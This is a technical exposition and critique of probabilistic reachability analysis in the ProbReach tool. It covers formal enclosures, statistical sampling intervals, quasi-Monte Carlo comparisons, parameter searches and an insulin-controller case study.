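In section 3.6.2 of the thesis, Shmarov proves the claim under an added assumption. The enclosure's width can be reduced to any epsilon if the model has no invariants, all its parameters are continuous and random, and two formulas are robust for every parameter value p: "the system reaches the goal for p" and "the system does not reach the goal for p". He then extends the result to models that also have discrete random parameters. The assumption excludes the tank and the system from the previous section that reaches the goal when −pt > 0. If p in that system is uniform between −1 and 1, the lower bound can approach 0.5, but the upper bound can stay at 1.

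Taken literally, however, the assumption excludes almost everything else too. The proof sketch for delta-complete procedures turned a formula into a single number, which is positive when the formula is true with room to spare and negative when it is false with room to spare. The margin at p is this number for the formula "the system reaches the goal for p". If the margin is zero, either this formula or its negation is false by a margin of zero, and so is not robust. The assumption therefore requires that the margin is never zero. But the margin changes continuously over the parameter box, so it cannot change sign without passing through zero. It must then have the same sign everywhere, so either every parameter value reaches the goal or none does, and the probability is 1 or 0.

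A weaker condition is enough, namely that the values with a margin of zero have a total probability of zero. Any other value lies in some small box on which the margin stays away from zero, and the solver decides such a box once delta is small enough. ProbReach reduces delta as the boxes shrink, so eventually only the zero-margin values remain undecided. If these have a positive probability, as in the tank, the undecided probability may never fall below it.

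Equations in the jump conditions or the goal, such as the ball's bounce at height 0, can violate even this weaker condition, because an equation holds with no margin. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the ball's lower bound will ever rise, although Shmarov's narrow enclosures show that it does in practice.

A user cannot tell whether an enclosure has stopped shrinking or is shrinking slowly. The enclosure may not reach the requested epsilon, but the user can always see its current width.

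### What the complexity theorem means

In the theory paper, Shmarov and Zuliani also classify how hard the computation is. Their theorem places the algorithm in the class NP^((Σ₂^P)^C), which is easiest to read from the inside out:

- C is the complexity of computing the functions in the model.
- Σ₂^P is the class for formulas that begin with "there is" followed by "for all", such as the one that ProbReach has to refute to place a box inside the goal set.
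- NP stands for finding a suitable partition into boxes, given a way to decide each box.

If the functions are computable in polynomial time, this is the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. For models with Lipschitz-continuous differential equations, the problem is PSPACE-complete by the theorem. A computer can therefore solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the input size, and it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case.

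The differential equations alone account for this difficulty. Gao and colleagues cite a proof that computing the solution of a single such equation can be PSPACE-complete, and they show that deciding bounded formulas with these equations, up to a delta, is in the same complexity class. According to the theorem, adding random parameters does not move the problem into a harder class. This is plausible in terms of memory, since a program can examine the boxes one at a time and keep only the running totals.

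The NP part of the proof measures the work against the size of the partition, which can itself be very large. With one random parameter and one threshold, each round leaves a single mixed box, so a thousandfold reduction in width takes about ten more rounds. With two parameters, the boundary of the goal set is usually a curve. Halving the sides of the boxes roughly halves the undecided probability but doubles the number of boxes along the curve. For a smooth boundary and n parameters, a width of epsilon takes on the order of (1/epsilon)ⁿ⁻¹ boxes. With three parameters and an epsilon of 0.001, that is about a million boxes, each needing at least one solver call.

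In his thesis, Shmarov describes the computational complexity as exponential in both the number of parameters and the reachability depth. One improvement he proposes is to measure how strongly each parameter affects the system and use this when splitting boxes. At present, ProbReach halves every side of an undecided box, including the sides of parameters that barely influence whether the system reaches the goal.

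## Statistical estimation when exact enclosures cost too much

With more than about three random parameters, a narrow probability enclosure can take an impractical number of boxes. ProbReach's statistical mode avoids boxes by sampling each random parameter from its distribution, running the solver to decide whether the system reaches the goal for those values, and repeating this many times. The share of samples for which the system reaches the goal is an estimate of the probability. Sampling draws likely values more often, so this mode doesn't need to integrate densities or cut off their tails.

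The number of draws needed for a given precision does not depend on the number of parameters, because each draw ends in a yes or a no however many parameters the model has. In a 2017 talk, Shmarov and Zuliani contrast this with the exponential growth in the computation the formal mode needs. The statistical guarantee is weaker. At 99% confidence, up to one run in a hundred may return an interval that does not contain the exact probability, and the output does not show which runs those are.

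In this mode, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many draws. At 99% confidence, a width of 0.001 takes about 10.6 million draws by the formula given below. For the ball with one random parameter, twelve splits were enough for a narrower enclosure. By the rough count in the previous section, three parameters take on the order of a million boxes at this width and four take a billion, but the number of draws stays at 10.6 million. Sampling therefore becomes worthwhile at around three or four parameters, or with fewer if a wider interval is acceptable.

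### Draws that the solver cannot decide

Textbook Monte Carlo estimation assumes that we can observe the outcome of every draw. For a hybrid system this is not always possible, because reachability is undecidable even when every parameter has a fixed value. An ordinary simulator would still return an answer in borderline cases, but the user would not know which answers might be wrong.

Shmarov instead treats each draw as a box of width zero and runs the procedure from the section on boxes. The only variables left in the formula are the mode durations, so the difficulty of a solver call depends on the reachability depth and not on the number of parameters. A single point cannot be a mixed box, so the procedure can return *undet* only because of a false alarm or because of the formulas themselves, for example when a jump can happen at several moments.

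The undecided draws are then counted in two ways:

- The lower estimate, S, is the share of draws for which the procedure returns *sat*. It counts every undecided draw as a miss.
- The upper estimate, U, is the share of draws for which the procedure does not return *unsat*. It counts every undecided draw as a hit.

Suppose 390 of 1,000 draws reach the goal, 600 miss it and 10 remain undecided. Then S is 0.39 and U is 0.40. If we knew the outcomes of the ten undecided draws, the estimate would be between these two numbers. To allow for sampling error, the algorithm extends this range by a half-width h on each side, giving the interval from S − h to U + h. Its width is 2h plus the share of undecided draws.

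An imprecise solver therefore widens the interval without biasing it. Leaving out the undecided draws could bias it, because they are not a random selection. They tend to lie near the boundary of the goal set, and there is no reason to expect half of them to be hits.

Delta shrinks along with the boxes in the formal mode, but in the statistical mode the user chooses one delta for the whole run. Shmarov notes that the interval is never wider than 2h if the formulas are robust at that delta for every parameter value. A model with continuous parameters that can both reach and miss the goal will rarely meet this condition, since some values are always within delta of the boundary. In practice, the interval's width depends on how many draws land there. If the jump conditions contain equations, the solver may also leave every hit undecided, and S then stays at 0. In the runs on the ball, the solver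 decided almost every draw.

### A sample size fixed in advance

The first of the two sampling algorithms in the thesis (Algorithm 7) uses the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality to compute the number of draws before sampling starts. For n independent outcomes that are each 0 or 1, the chance that their average exceeds its expected value by h or more is at most e^(−2nh²). The same bound applies to the chance that the average falls short by h or more.

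The expected value of S is at most the exact probability, because S counts only certain hits. The lower end of the interval, S − h, can therefore exceed the exact probability only if S exceeds its own expected value by more than h. The same reasoning applies to the upper end. Adding the two chances gives:

chance that the interval misses the exact probability ≤ 2e^(−2nh²)

S and U come from the same draws, so they are not independent, but we can add the two chances anyway. Setting the right-hand side equal to 1 − c, where c is the desired confidence, gives the sample size:

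n = ln(2/(1 − c)) / (2h²)

For h = 0.005 and c = 0.99, this is 105,967 draws. Replacing the 2 inside the logarithm with a 1 would give 92,104, which is correct for a one-sided claim such as "the probability is at most U + h". With that many draws, each end of a two-sided interval could fail with a 1% chance, so the guaranteed confidence would be only 98%.

Shmarov tested the algorithm on the ball with K = 0.7, for which the exact probability is 0.392964:

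| Delta | Requested width (2h) | Confidence | Draws | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 119,780 | [0.389241, 0.399306] |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 119,780 | [0.387235, 0.397235] |
| 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 479,117 | [0.389857, 0.394857] |
| 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.999 | 663,504 | [0.390762, 0.395762] |

All four intervals contain the exact value. The first is 0.000065 wider than requested, which corresponds to about eight undecided draws out of 119,780. With the smaller delta, the extra width disappears. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes 38% more draws, while halving the interval's width takes four times as many draws.

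The numbers of draws in the table do not match the formula, which gives 105,967 for the first two rows, 423,866 for the third and 608,073 for the last. They do match if we replace c with its square root. An earlier version of the argument may have used two separate intervals, one around S and one around U. If the two were independent and each held with probability √c, both would hold with probability c. The argument above works without the square root, so the extra draws only raise the guaranteed confidence, from 99% to about 99.5% in the first three rows.

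### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The Chernoff-Hoeffding formula gives the same number of draws whatever the probability is. But yes-or-no outcomes vary most when the probability is one half and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 1, which means many runs could stop sooner. The second algorithm in the thesis (Algorithm 8) checks after every draw whether it can stop.

The algorithm takes a Bayesian approach, representing what we know about the unknown probability as a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. The distribution before any draws, called the prior, is a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Shmarov uses α = β = 1 in his case studies, which makes every probability equally plausible at first. After n draws with x hits, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is also a Beta distribution, with parameters x + α and n − x + β.

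Because some draws are undecided, x may be unknown. It lies between s, the number of certain hits, and u, the number of draws that are not certain misses. More hits shift the posterior upwards, so the posteriors for s and u bound the one for x from either side. Their means are:

p_sat = (s + α)/(n + α + β)

p_usat = (u + α)/(n + α + β)

The interval runs from p_sat − h to p_usat + h, cut off at 0 and 1. Write F_s and F_u for the cumulative distribution functions of the two posteriors, which give the probability of a value up to a given point. Then the posterior probability of the interval is at least

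F_u(p_usat + h) − F_s(p_sat − h)

and the algorithm stops as soon as this number reaches c. Shmarov proves that it stops with probability 1. This holds even if some draws stay undecided, because the rule depends on the posterior probability of the interval and not on its width.

These are his results for the ball:

| K | Exact probability | Delta | Requested width | Confidence | Draws | Interval |
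|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.39296 | 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 63,098 | [0.384350, 0.394413] |
| 0.7 | 0.39296 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 63,352 | [0.388787, 0.398787] |
| 0.7 | 0.39296 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | 0.99 | 253,363 | [0.391046, 0.396046] |
| 0.7 | 0.39296 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | 0.999 | 412,977 | [0.389728, 0.394728] |
| 0.9 | 0.69620 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | 0.999 | 366,947 | [0.692939, 0.697939] |
| 0.5 | 0.14728 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | 0.999 | 217,898 | [0.145017, 0.150021] |
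| 0.5 | 0.14728 | 10⁻¹² | 0.005 | 0.999 | 215,742 | [0.143237, 0.148237] |

Again, every interval contains the exact value. For large samples, the number of draws is close to z²p(1 − p)/h², where p is the exact probability, h is the interval's half-width, and z is 2.576 for 99% confidence. For p = 0.393 and h = 0.005 this gives about 63,300, which agrees well with the second row. Algorithm 7 used 119,780 draws for the same width and confidence, so Shmarov describes the Bayesian method as needing almost half as many. But Algorithm 7's formula requires only 105,967 draws, which makes the saving about 40%.

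In the second-to-last row, the interval is 0.000004 wider than requested, about what a single undecided draw would add. Shmarov reduced delta to 10⁻¹² to get rid of it.

### Posterior probability is not coverage

Algorithm 7 guarantees coverage, which is a property of the procedure. If it runs with c = 0.99, at least 99% of runs return an interval that contains the exact probability, whatever that probability is. Algorithm 8 guarantees the posterior probability for a single run. With c = 0.99, the exact probability lies in the interval from that run with a probability of 99%, given the prior and the observed outcomes. The pseudo-code for Algorithm 8 in the thesis, however, labels the input c a coverage probability.

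The difference can be large when the prior is badly chosen. Suppose a user expects the goal to be very rare and sets α = 1 and β = 1,000, with h = 0.005 and c = 0.99. Nearly all of the prior lies below 0.006, so the algorithm stops after a single draw, whether it is a hit or a miss, and returns an interval that ends below 0.007. For the ball with K = 0.7, the exact probability is 0.393, so every run would return an interval that excludes it. The algorithm would still compute the posterior probability correctly, but from a prior that gives almost no probability to values near 0.393.

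With α = β = 1 and tens of thousands of draws, the prior has little influence, and the coverage is close to c for probabilities well away from 0 and 1. Someone who needs guaranteed coverage can use Algorithm 7, which requires more draws.

Shmarov also ran the Bayesian algorithm on models with up to four random parameters, requesting intervals of width 0.01 at 99% confidence. If a model had a nondeterministic parameter, a search procedure first picked its value. Two small test models have known probabilities. In the "good" model, the probability is always 0.1, and the algorithm returned the intervals [0.09031, 0.10031] and [0.09180, 0.10180]. In the "bad" model, the probability is (2n − 1)², where n is a nondeterministic parameter. At n = 0.98737, the probability is 0.9501, and the algorithm returned [0.94413, 0.95413].

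A larger model describes the concentration of an anaesthetic in the body when the infusion rate changes by a random amount at four moments. The formal mode enclosed the probability of reaching an unsafe concentration in [0.009769, 0.042274]. Sampling gave [0.01378, 0.02378], which lies inside that enclosure and is less than a third as wide. In a model of two cars that may collide, which has two random parameters, undecided draws widened one interval to [0.42465, 0.43479], slightly more than the requested width.

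### More evenly spread points

Random draws form clusters and leave gaps, so their average converges slowly. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace them with a fixed sequence, such as the Sobol sequence, whose points cover the parameter space more evenly. In the best case, the error with n points shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for random draws.

*An evaluation of estimation techniques for probabilistic reachability* (Vasileva and Zuliani, 2018) examines whether ProbReach could benefit from quasi-Monte Carlo sampling. Its error is hard to bound. The Koksma-Hlawka inequality limits the error to the product of two numbers, which measure how much the function varies and how unevenly the points are spread, and both are very hard to compute. For reachability, the function to integrate is 1 inside the goal set and 0 outside. With two or more parameters, its variation in the sense of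 the inequality is infinite whenever the boundary is slanted or curved, so the inequality gives no useful bound. The usual statistical error estimates do not help either, because the points are not independent.

Randomised quasi-Monte Carlo gets around this by shifting the whole sequence by a random amount and wrapping points that leave the unit cube around to the opposite side. The shifted points are still evenly spread, and the average over them is an unbiased estimate. Repeating this with several independent shifts gives independent estimates, whose differences indicate the error.

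Vasileva and Zuliani compared eight ways of computing an interval. They ran the Bayesian interval on ordinary random draws. On randomised Sobol points they ran an interval based on the central limit theorem (the sample mean plus or minus z standard errors) and five relatives of it, named Wilson, Agresti-Coull, logit, Anscombe and arcsine. The eighth, Qint, is a recent method for estimating the variance of a quasi-Monte Carlo average. Every reported figure is an average over ten runs. This selection shows the numbers of draws for a width of 0.01 and a confidence of 99%:

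| Model | Probability | Bayesian | Central limit | Arcsine | Qint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, maximum | 0.1 | 24,252 | 24,025 | 26,681 | 23,136 |
| Collision with two random parameters, maximum | 0.36 to 0.50 | 65,109 | 64,804 | 104,637 | 62,485 |
| Anaesthesia | 0.009 to 0.042 | 5,801 | 4,847 | 5,522 | 4,804 |
| Bad, minimum | 0.0000004 | 2,590 | 96 | 347 | 94 |

When the probability is not close to 0 or 1, all the methods except arcsine need similar numbers of draws, and Qint needs slightly fewer than the rest. Using evenly spread points barely changed the sample size. For a probability of 0.1, the formula for independent random draws gives about 23,900, and the central limit interval used 24,025. We would expect this because the stopping rule uses the standard deviation of the individual outcomes as if the draws were independent, so it does not account for any accuracy gained by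 spreading the points evenly.

It is also not entirely clear how evenly the points were spread. The randomisation is described as adding sequences of random points to the Sobol points. If each point received its own independent shift, the result would be ordinary random draws.

In plots of the actual error, quasi-Monte Carlo was more accurate than random draws on all the tested models. Vasileva and Zuliani conclude that intervals based on random draws "should not be trusted", partly because the error of one estimate was still 0.005 with close to 10,000 draws. But an error of this size is normal with that many draws, since the standard error at 10,000 draws is 0.003 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.005 for a probability of 0.5. A valid confidence interval is wide enough to allow for such errors.

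### Which intervals fail near 0 and 1

Several of the methods fail if none of the draws reaches the goal. The sample standard deviation is then 0, so the ordinary central limit interval has no width. The logit interval requires the logarithm of 0, which is undefined, so Vasileva and Zuliani used the Anscombe formula instead. The original version of Qint returned no result for the two models with the smallest probabilities.

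The arcsine interval returns a result, but it is wrong. For the "bad" model at its minimum, where the probability is 0.0000004, the interval runs from 0.00131 to 0.00959 at 99% confidence. At 99.999%, where it should be more conservative, it starts even higher, at 0.00445. The cause appears to be the formula, which converts the estimate to an angle, subtracts a margin and squares the sine of the result. With no hits, the margin is larger than the angle, so the difference is negative and squaring its sine gives a positive lower end. Putting the reported numbers of draws into the formula reproduces both lower ends. Replacing negative angles with 0 would have given an interval that starts at 0 and contains the exact probability.

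Vasileva and Zuliani repair the central limit interval by setting the standard deviation to 1/n² for as long as all outcomes are the same. They recommend the modified interval for probabilities near 0 and 1 because it needs the fewest draws there. They recommend the unmodified interval for all other probabilities because it is the simplest of several methods that perform about equally well.

The recommendation for probabilities near 0 and 1 is hard to accept. For the "bad" model, the modified interval stopped after an average of 96 draws and returned [0, 0.005] with a stated confidence of 99%. If the exact probability were 0.006, all 96 independent draws would miss the goal 56% of the time. To rule out every probability above 0.005 with 99% confidence, we would need 919 independent misses in a row. Evenly spread points improve the odds of hitting a goal set that forms one solid region, but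 the evaluation does not bound this effect.

The same problem occurs at a probability of 0.005 and a confidence of 99.99%. The modified interval used 1,078 draws on average, and the Bayesian interval used 4,440. The central limit formula requires about 3,000 when calculated with the exact standard deviation. Some runs probably stop very early because, by chance, they have no hits yet. This would also explain why, as Vasileva and Zuliani observe, the central limit interval tends to underestimate small probabilities. Averaging the intervals from ten runs can hide such failures, since the average may contain the exact value even when several of the ten intervals do not. A test of coverage would have to count how many of the individual intervals contain the exact value.

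The Clopper-Pearson interval is safer for small probabilities. Vasileva and Zuliani describe it but leave it out of their result tables. It is computed from the exact binomial distribution, and for a sample size fixed in advance, its coverage is never below the stated confidence. If 528 independent draws all miss the goal, the 99% interval is [0, 0.01]. As before, undecided draws count as misses for the lower end and as hits for the upper end.

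## Parameters that are unknown rather than random

A model with a nondeterministic parameter has no single reachability probability. Each value of the parameter gives its own, so the answer is a function. For the bouncing ball with its random speed and angle, the closed form gives these values for different K:

| K | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the goal | 0.147 | 0.252 | 0.393 | 0.550 | 0.696 |

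The model does not specify how likely each K is, so we have no basis for averaging these numbers. We can only say that the probability lies between 0.147 and 0.696. For the ball, every number in between is the probability for some K, but in general the range can have gaps. For example, if we fix the speed at 25, only a launch at 45 degrees can reach the goal, so the probability is 0 for K below about 0.7537 and 0.9 for K above that.

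How we use the function depends on why the parameter is unknown. If K is an unmeasured property of a ball, the lowest and highest probabilities matter. If K is a design choice, such as the ball's material, we need only the value of K that gives the best probability.

### Why an enclosure can be too wide

For a box of nondeterministic values, ProbReach computes one interval that must contain the probability for every value in the box. Each solver call now covers a box of random values combined with the box of nondeterministic ones, so ProbReach can decide a box only if all these combinations have the same outcome. However finely ProbReach splits the random parameters, this limits how far the two bounds can move:

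- The lower bound cannot rise above the probability that a draw reaches the goal for all values in the nondeterministic box.
- The upper bound cannot fall below the probability that a draw reaches the goal for at least one value in the box.

The probabilities we want lie between these two limits, but they can be far from both. Suppose r is random and uniform between 0 and 1, and z is unknown and either 0 or 1. The system reaches the goal if z = 0 and r is below 0.5, or if z = 1 and r is at least 0.5. The probability is 0.5 for either value of z. But for every r, the system reaches the goal with one value of z and misses it with the other, so a solver call that covers both values cannot decide any box of r, and the enclosure stays at [0, 1]. Treating each value of z separately gives the correct probability of 0.5.

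The loose interval is the range of probabilities if someone could choose z after seeing r, and so could always reach the goal or always miss it. ProbReach instead defines the probability for a fixed z, chosen without knowledge of r.

The "good" test model that Shmarov used for sampling shows the same effect with a continuous parameter n between 0 and 1. Again r is uniform, and the system reaches the goal if r lies between 0.9n and 0.9n + 0.1. If n is not split, the enclosure is [0, 1], although the probability is 0.1 for every n. The "bad" model has the same enclosure, but for that model [0, 1] is the exact range of the probability.

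For the ball, the two limits are the exact extremes of the function. A higher K always lets the ball travel farther, so the draws that reach the goal for every K in an interval are those that reach it for the lowest K, and the draws that reach it for some K are those that reach it for the highest. The limits are loose only when two values of the unknown parameter have different sets of draws that reach the goal, and neither set contains the other.

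### Splitting the unknown parameter

When an enclosure is still too wide at the end of a round, ProbReach also splits the nondeterministic box by halving every side, and continues with each piece separately. Each piece starts with the enclosure of the box it came from, which remains valid, and with the random boxes that are still undecided.

In the good model, the limits for a piece of width w (below 1/9) are 0.1 − 0.9w and 0.1 + 0.9w. Shmarov ran the model with 128 pieces, so the enclosures are at least about 0.014 wide. Repeated halving would need to reach 2,048 pieces to bring the width below his epsilon of 0.001.

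ProbReach stops splitting a piece when its enclosure is no wider than epsilon or when the piece is no larger than rho, a limit set by the user. In one run on the ball, Shmarov set epsilon to 0.001 and rho to 0.05, and ProbReach returned 14 enclosures, all far wider than epsilon. For K between 0.5 and 0.525 the enclosure was [0.14395, 0.17195]. The exact range there is 0.1473 to 0.1698, so most of the width comes from the function's variation over the piece, and the rest from random boxes that were still undecided when the piece reached its size limit. With rho = 0.01, ProbReach returned 64 enclosures, which were narrower. Shmarov also ran the ball with epsilon = 0.01 and no limit on the size of the pieces, and every enclosure was narrower than 0.01. That takes at least 55 pieces, since the function rises by 0.549 in total.

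Without rho, some runs would never end. If the speed is fixed at 25, the enclosure for any piece with values of K on both sides of 0.7537 must contain both 0 and 0.9, however small the piece is.

In their 2017 talk, Shmarov and Zuliani list three conditions under which the enclosures can be arbitrarily narrow: the formulas are robust, the probability function is continuous, and the model has at least one continuous random parameter. Continuity alone is not enough. In a modified version of the example with r and z, z can be any number from 0 to 1, and the goal is r below 0.5 when z is below 0.5, and r of at least 0.5 otherwise. The probability is 0.5 for every z, so the probability function is continuous, but any piece that contains 0.5 and some smaller values has an enclosure of [0, 1].

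The robustness condition rules out this example, but it also rules out almost every useful model. The weaker condition on zero margins can be adapted to require that, for each fixed value of the nondeterministic parameters, the draws with a margin of zero have a total probability of zero. Any other draw keeps its outcome when the nondeterministic parameters change slightly, so the share of draws with mixed outcomes tends to zero as the pieces shrink. The example fails this condition at z = 0.5, where every draw has a margin of zero.

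### Searching for the highest or lowest probability

Narrow enclosures also make it possible to approximate the parameter values with the lowest and highest probabilities. For the lowest, Smolka and Zuliani choose the centre of the piece whose enclosure has the lowest midpoint. They prove that if all enclosures are at most epsilon wide, the probability at the chosen value exceeds the true minimum by less than 1.5 epsilon. A slightly more careful argument lowers this bound to epsilon. The probability at the chosen value is at most epsilon/2 above the midpoint of its enclosure. That midpoint is no higher than the midpoint for the piece with the true minimum, which is itself at most epsilon/2 above the minimum.

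With more than a few parameters this takes too many boxes, so the statistical mode uses a search called the cross-entropy method. To look for the highest probability for the ball, it works like this:

1. Draw a batch of values of K from a normal distribution. At first its mean is the centre of the permitted range (0.7) and its standard deviation is half the width of the range (0.2). Discard values outside the range.
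2. Estimate the probability for each remaining value, using the Bayesian algorithm from the previous section.
3. Rank the values by the midpoints of their confidence intervals and keep the best few, for example the top tenth.
4. Replace the mean and standard deviation of the normal distribution with those of the values kept.
5. Repeat with the new distribution until its variance falls below a chosen limit or the search has run for a maximum number of rounds.

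The name comes from step 4, which chooses the distribution in a family that is closest to an ideal one, as measured by cross-entropy. In the first round, a draw from a normal distribution falls inside the range 68% of the time with one parameter but 32% of the time with three, so ProbReach draws extra values to compensate. It can also use a Beta distribution, whose values always stay inside the range but, depending on its shape, may rarely fall near the ends.

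Shmarov reports six searches on the ball. The true maximum is 0.6962, at K = 0.9, and the true minimum is 0.1473, at K = 0.5.

| Looking for | Distribution | K found | Exact probability there | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | normal | 0.8930 | 0.6868 | [0.6824, 0.6924] |
| Maximum | normal, larger batches | 0.8841 | 0.6745 | [0.6721, 0.6821] |
| Maximum | normal, keeping half of each batch | 0.8819 | 0.6715 | [0.6672, 0.6772] |
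| Minimum | normal | 0.5043 | 0.1509 | [0.1446, 0.1546] |
| Minimum | Beta | 0.5218 | 0.1668 | [0.1622, 0.1722] |
| Minimum | Beta, lower variance limit | 0.5277 | 0.1724 | [0.1712, 0.1812] |

All six intervals contain the probability at the K that the search found. Only the fourth contains the true extreme.

Shmarov finds it counterintuitive that larger batches gave a worse maximum. A likely reason is that these searches were too short. The variance starts at 0.04 and the limit was 0.01, so all three searches for the maximum stopped after two rounds, with 26 to 51 draws in total. With so few draws, the result depends mostly on how close one of them happens to fall to 0.9. In the last row, the variance limit was much lower and the search ran for four rounds, but it ended farther from the minimum. Once the distribution has narrowed around the wrong value, it rarely produces a draw far enough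 away to correct the mistake.

The ranking in step 3 also depends on how precise the estimates are. In a model of a braking car, the probability is lowest at a braking strength of 6, but the search stopped at 5.70. Shmarov attributes this to confidence intervals that were too wide to separate such small probabilities.

He also warns that the search can get stuck in a local extremum. His example is two searches on the bad model that ended at n = 0.987 and n = 0.029, with probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.89. But the function reaches its maximum of 1 at both ends of the range, so each search was approaching a global maximum when it stopped.

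### What the interval at the value found can prove

The confidence interval applies to only one parameter value, so it bounds the highest or lowest probability over all values in only one direction. The first search shows, with 99% confidence, that the highest probability for the ball is at least 0.682. It gives no upper limit, because some other K might have a much higher probability.

A one-sided result from a search is enough if we can choose the parameter. Once we have found a controller whose failure probability is below 0.01, it does not matter for safety whether a better one exists. If the goal set consists of unsafe states and the parameter is outside our control, such as the friction of a road, a search for the worst case can show that the system is too dangerous, but never that it is safe.

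The search reports the candidate that looked best, which is partly a matter of luck. If it evaluates 20 candidates with independent 99% intervals, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is about 18%, and a candidate is more likely to be selected if its interval errs in its favor. The pseudo-code in the thesis returns the selected candidate's interval from the search, so we should not read its confidence as 99%. Estimating the probability again at the selected value, with new draws, would correct this with little extra computation.

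### Choosing an insulin controller

The largest application of these methods is the 2017 study of an artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies do not produce enough insulin. An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control algorithm that sets the pump's rate. The pump delivers a low, constant "basal" dose and larger doses to cover meals. According to Shmarov, the commercial systems of the time automated only the basal dose, and patients still had to work out their meal doses themselves. The study was meant to automate the meal doses as well.

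#### The patient

The model of the patient is a standard one by Hovorka and colleagues, with eight differential equations. Two describe the mass of glucose in the blood (Q1) and in a second compartment that the sensor cannot observe (Q2). Three follow the insulin from under the skin into the blood, and another three describe its effects. The central equation is:

dQ1/dt = EGP0 (1 − x3) + UG + k12 Q2 − F01 − x1 Q1

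The body produces glucose at the rate EGP0 (1 − x3), which insulin reduces through x3. UG is the glucose absorbed from a meal, k12 Q2 is the flow back from the second compartment, F01 is a constant rate of consumption, and x1 Q1 is the flow out of the blood under the influence of insulin. Because x1 Q1 is a product of two variables, it is one of the terms that make the system nonlinear.

In the thesis, the meal term in this equation has an extra factor of 0.18, which must be a misprint because the formula for UG already converts grams into millimoles. With the extra factor, a meal of 75 grams would add 60 millimoles to a volume of 16 litres and raise the concentration by at most 3.75 mmol/L. Meals could then hardly cause the dangerous glucose levels that the study reports.

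Glucose is difficult to control because a controller that waits for it to rise always acts late. Absorption of a meal peaks after 40 minutes, but insulin takes longer because it passes through two stages under the skin, each with a time constant of 55 minutes.

#### The controller and the property

The controller is of the PID type, the most common kind in industry. It computes the insulin rate from the error e, which is the target value of Q1 minus its current value:

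u = Kp e + Ki ∫e dt + Kd de/dt

The three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The constants Kp, Ki and Kd, called gains, are the model's nondeterministic parameters. They have to be negative here because the error is negative when there is too much glucose. The target corresponds to 6.1 mmol/L. To express the integral in ProbReach's input language, Shmarov adds a variable whose rate of change is e.

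Real controllers run on a chip that updates the dose at fixed intervals. Smolka and Zuliani use a continuous controller instead, because every update would be a jump, and a day of updates would make the reachability depth far too large. The only jumps in their model are the second and third meals.

The model covers 24 hours with three meals, one for each mode. The sizes of the three meals and the two intervals between them are random. The intervals are normally distributed with a mean of 300 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. At each jump, the model replaces the old meal with the new one. This discards whatever remains of the old meal, which is less than 1% after 300 minutes.

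The goal is the unsafe state, in which the glucose concentration falls below 4 or rises above 16 mmol/L at any time during the day. Healthy values range from about 4 to 10 mmol/L. The upper limit is higher than this range because glucose inevitably rises for a while after meals, while the lower limit has no such margin because too little glucose is immediately dangerous.

#### Four steps

The first step finds the basal rate, with no meals and no random parameters, so the enclosure algorithm only sorts boxes into those where the system always, never or possibly satisfies the property. Shmarov asked for rates that bring Q1 to within 0.5 of its target after 2,000 minutes and keep it there for another 1,000. ProbReach returned the interval from 0.05534 to 0.05564 units of insulin per minute, and he chose 0.0555. All later steps start from the state after those 3,000 minutes.

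The second step searches for the gains. With five random parameters and three nondeterministic ones, halving every side of a box would split it into 256 pieces, so Shmarov used the cross-entropy method to minimise the probability of reaching the goal. To save time, he ranked the candidates using confidence intervals 0.1 wide. He then computed narrower intervals, 0.01 or 0.02 wide, for the gains he had found. If he computed these from new samples, they avoid the selection problem described above.

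He did this three times. Controller C1 is for a day on which all three meals have a mean of 60 grams of carbohydrate and a standard deviation of 20. C2 is for a more realistic day, with means of 40, 90 and 60 grams and a standard deviation of 10. C3 is for the same day as C2, but its goal also includes poor control, measured by two indices:

FI = ∫ e² dt and FIw = ∫ t² e² dt

FI adds up the squared error over the day, and FIw gives more weight to errors that persist until late. C3 fails if glucose becomes unsafe, if FI exceeds 3.5 million, or if FIw exceeds 70 billion. (The thesis prints these limits as 3.5 and 70. The powers of ten are in the slides by Shmarov and Zuliani.)

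The third step fixes the gains and treats the size of a single meal, between 0 and 120 grams, as the unknown parameter. The goal is to find which meal sizes, starting from the steady state, never lead to unsafe glucose within 12 hours. Because there are no random parameters, the formal mode computes the answer.

These are the results, with C0 standing for the basal rate alone:

| Controller | Mean meal sizes (g) | Probability of reaching the goal, 99% confidence | Largest safe single meal (g) |
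|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 60, 60, 60 | [0.86956, 0.88956] | 75 |
| C0 | 40, 90, 60 | [0.98861, 1] | 75 |
| C1 | 60, 60, 60 | [0.09946, 0.10946] | 88.1 |
| C2 | 40, 90, 60 | [0.20711, 0.21711] | 88.07 |
| C3 | 40, 90, 60 | [0.3324, 0.3524] | 87.68 |

In the fourth step, Shmarov tested all the controllers on one fixed day, with meals of 50, 100 and 70 grams at intervals of 300 minutes:

| Controller | Glucose stays safe | FI (millions) | FIw (billions) |
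|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | no | 26.2 | 847.5 |
| C1 | yes | 3.89 | 114.5 |
| C2 | no | 3.96 | 81.6 |
| C3 | yes | 3.96 | 74.9 |

#### Reading the results

The controllers reduce the probability of an unsafe day from about 0.88 to about 0.10 on the first meal plan, and from nearly 1 to about 0.21 on the second. With C1's gains, glucose rising at 4 millimoles per minute adds about 0.24 units of insulin per minute through the derivative term, more than four times the basal rate. An excess of 100 millimoles adds only about 0.06 through the proportional term. The controller therefore reacts mainly to how fast glucose is rising, which makes up for some of the delay caused by slow absorption.

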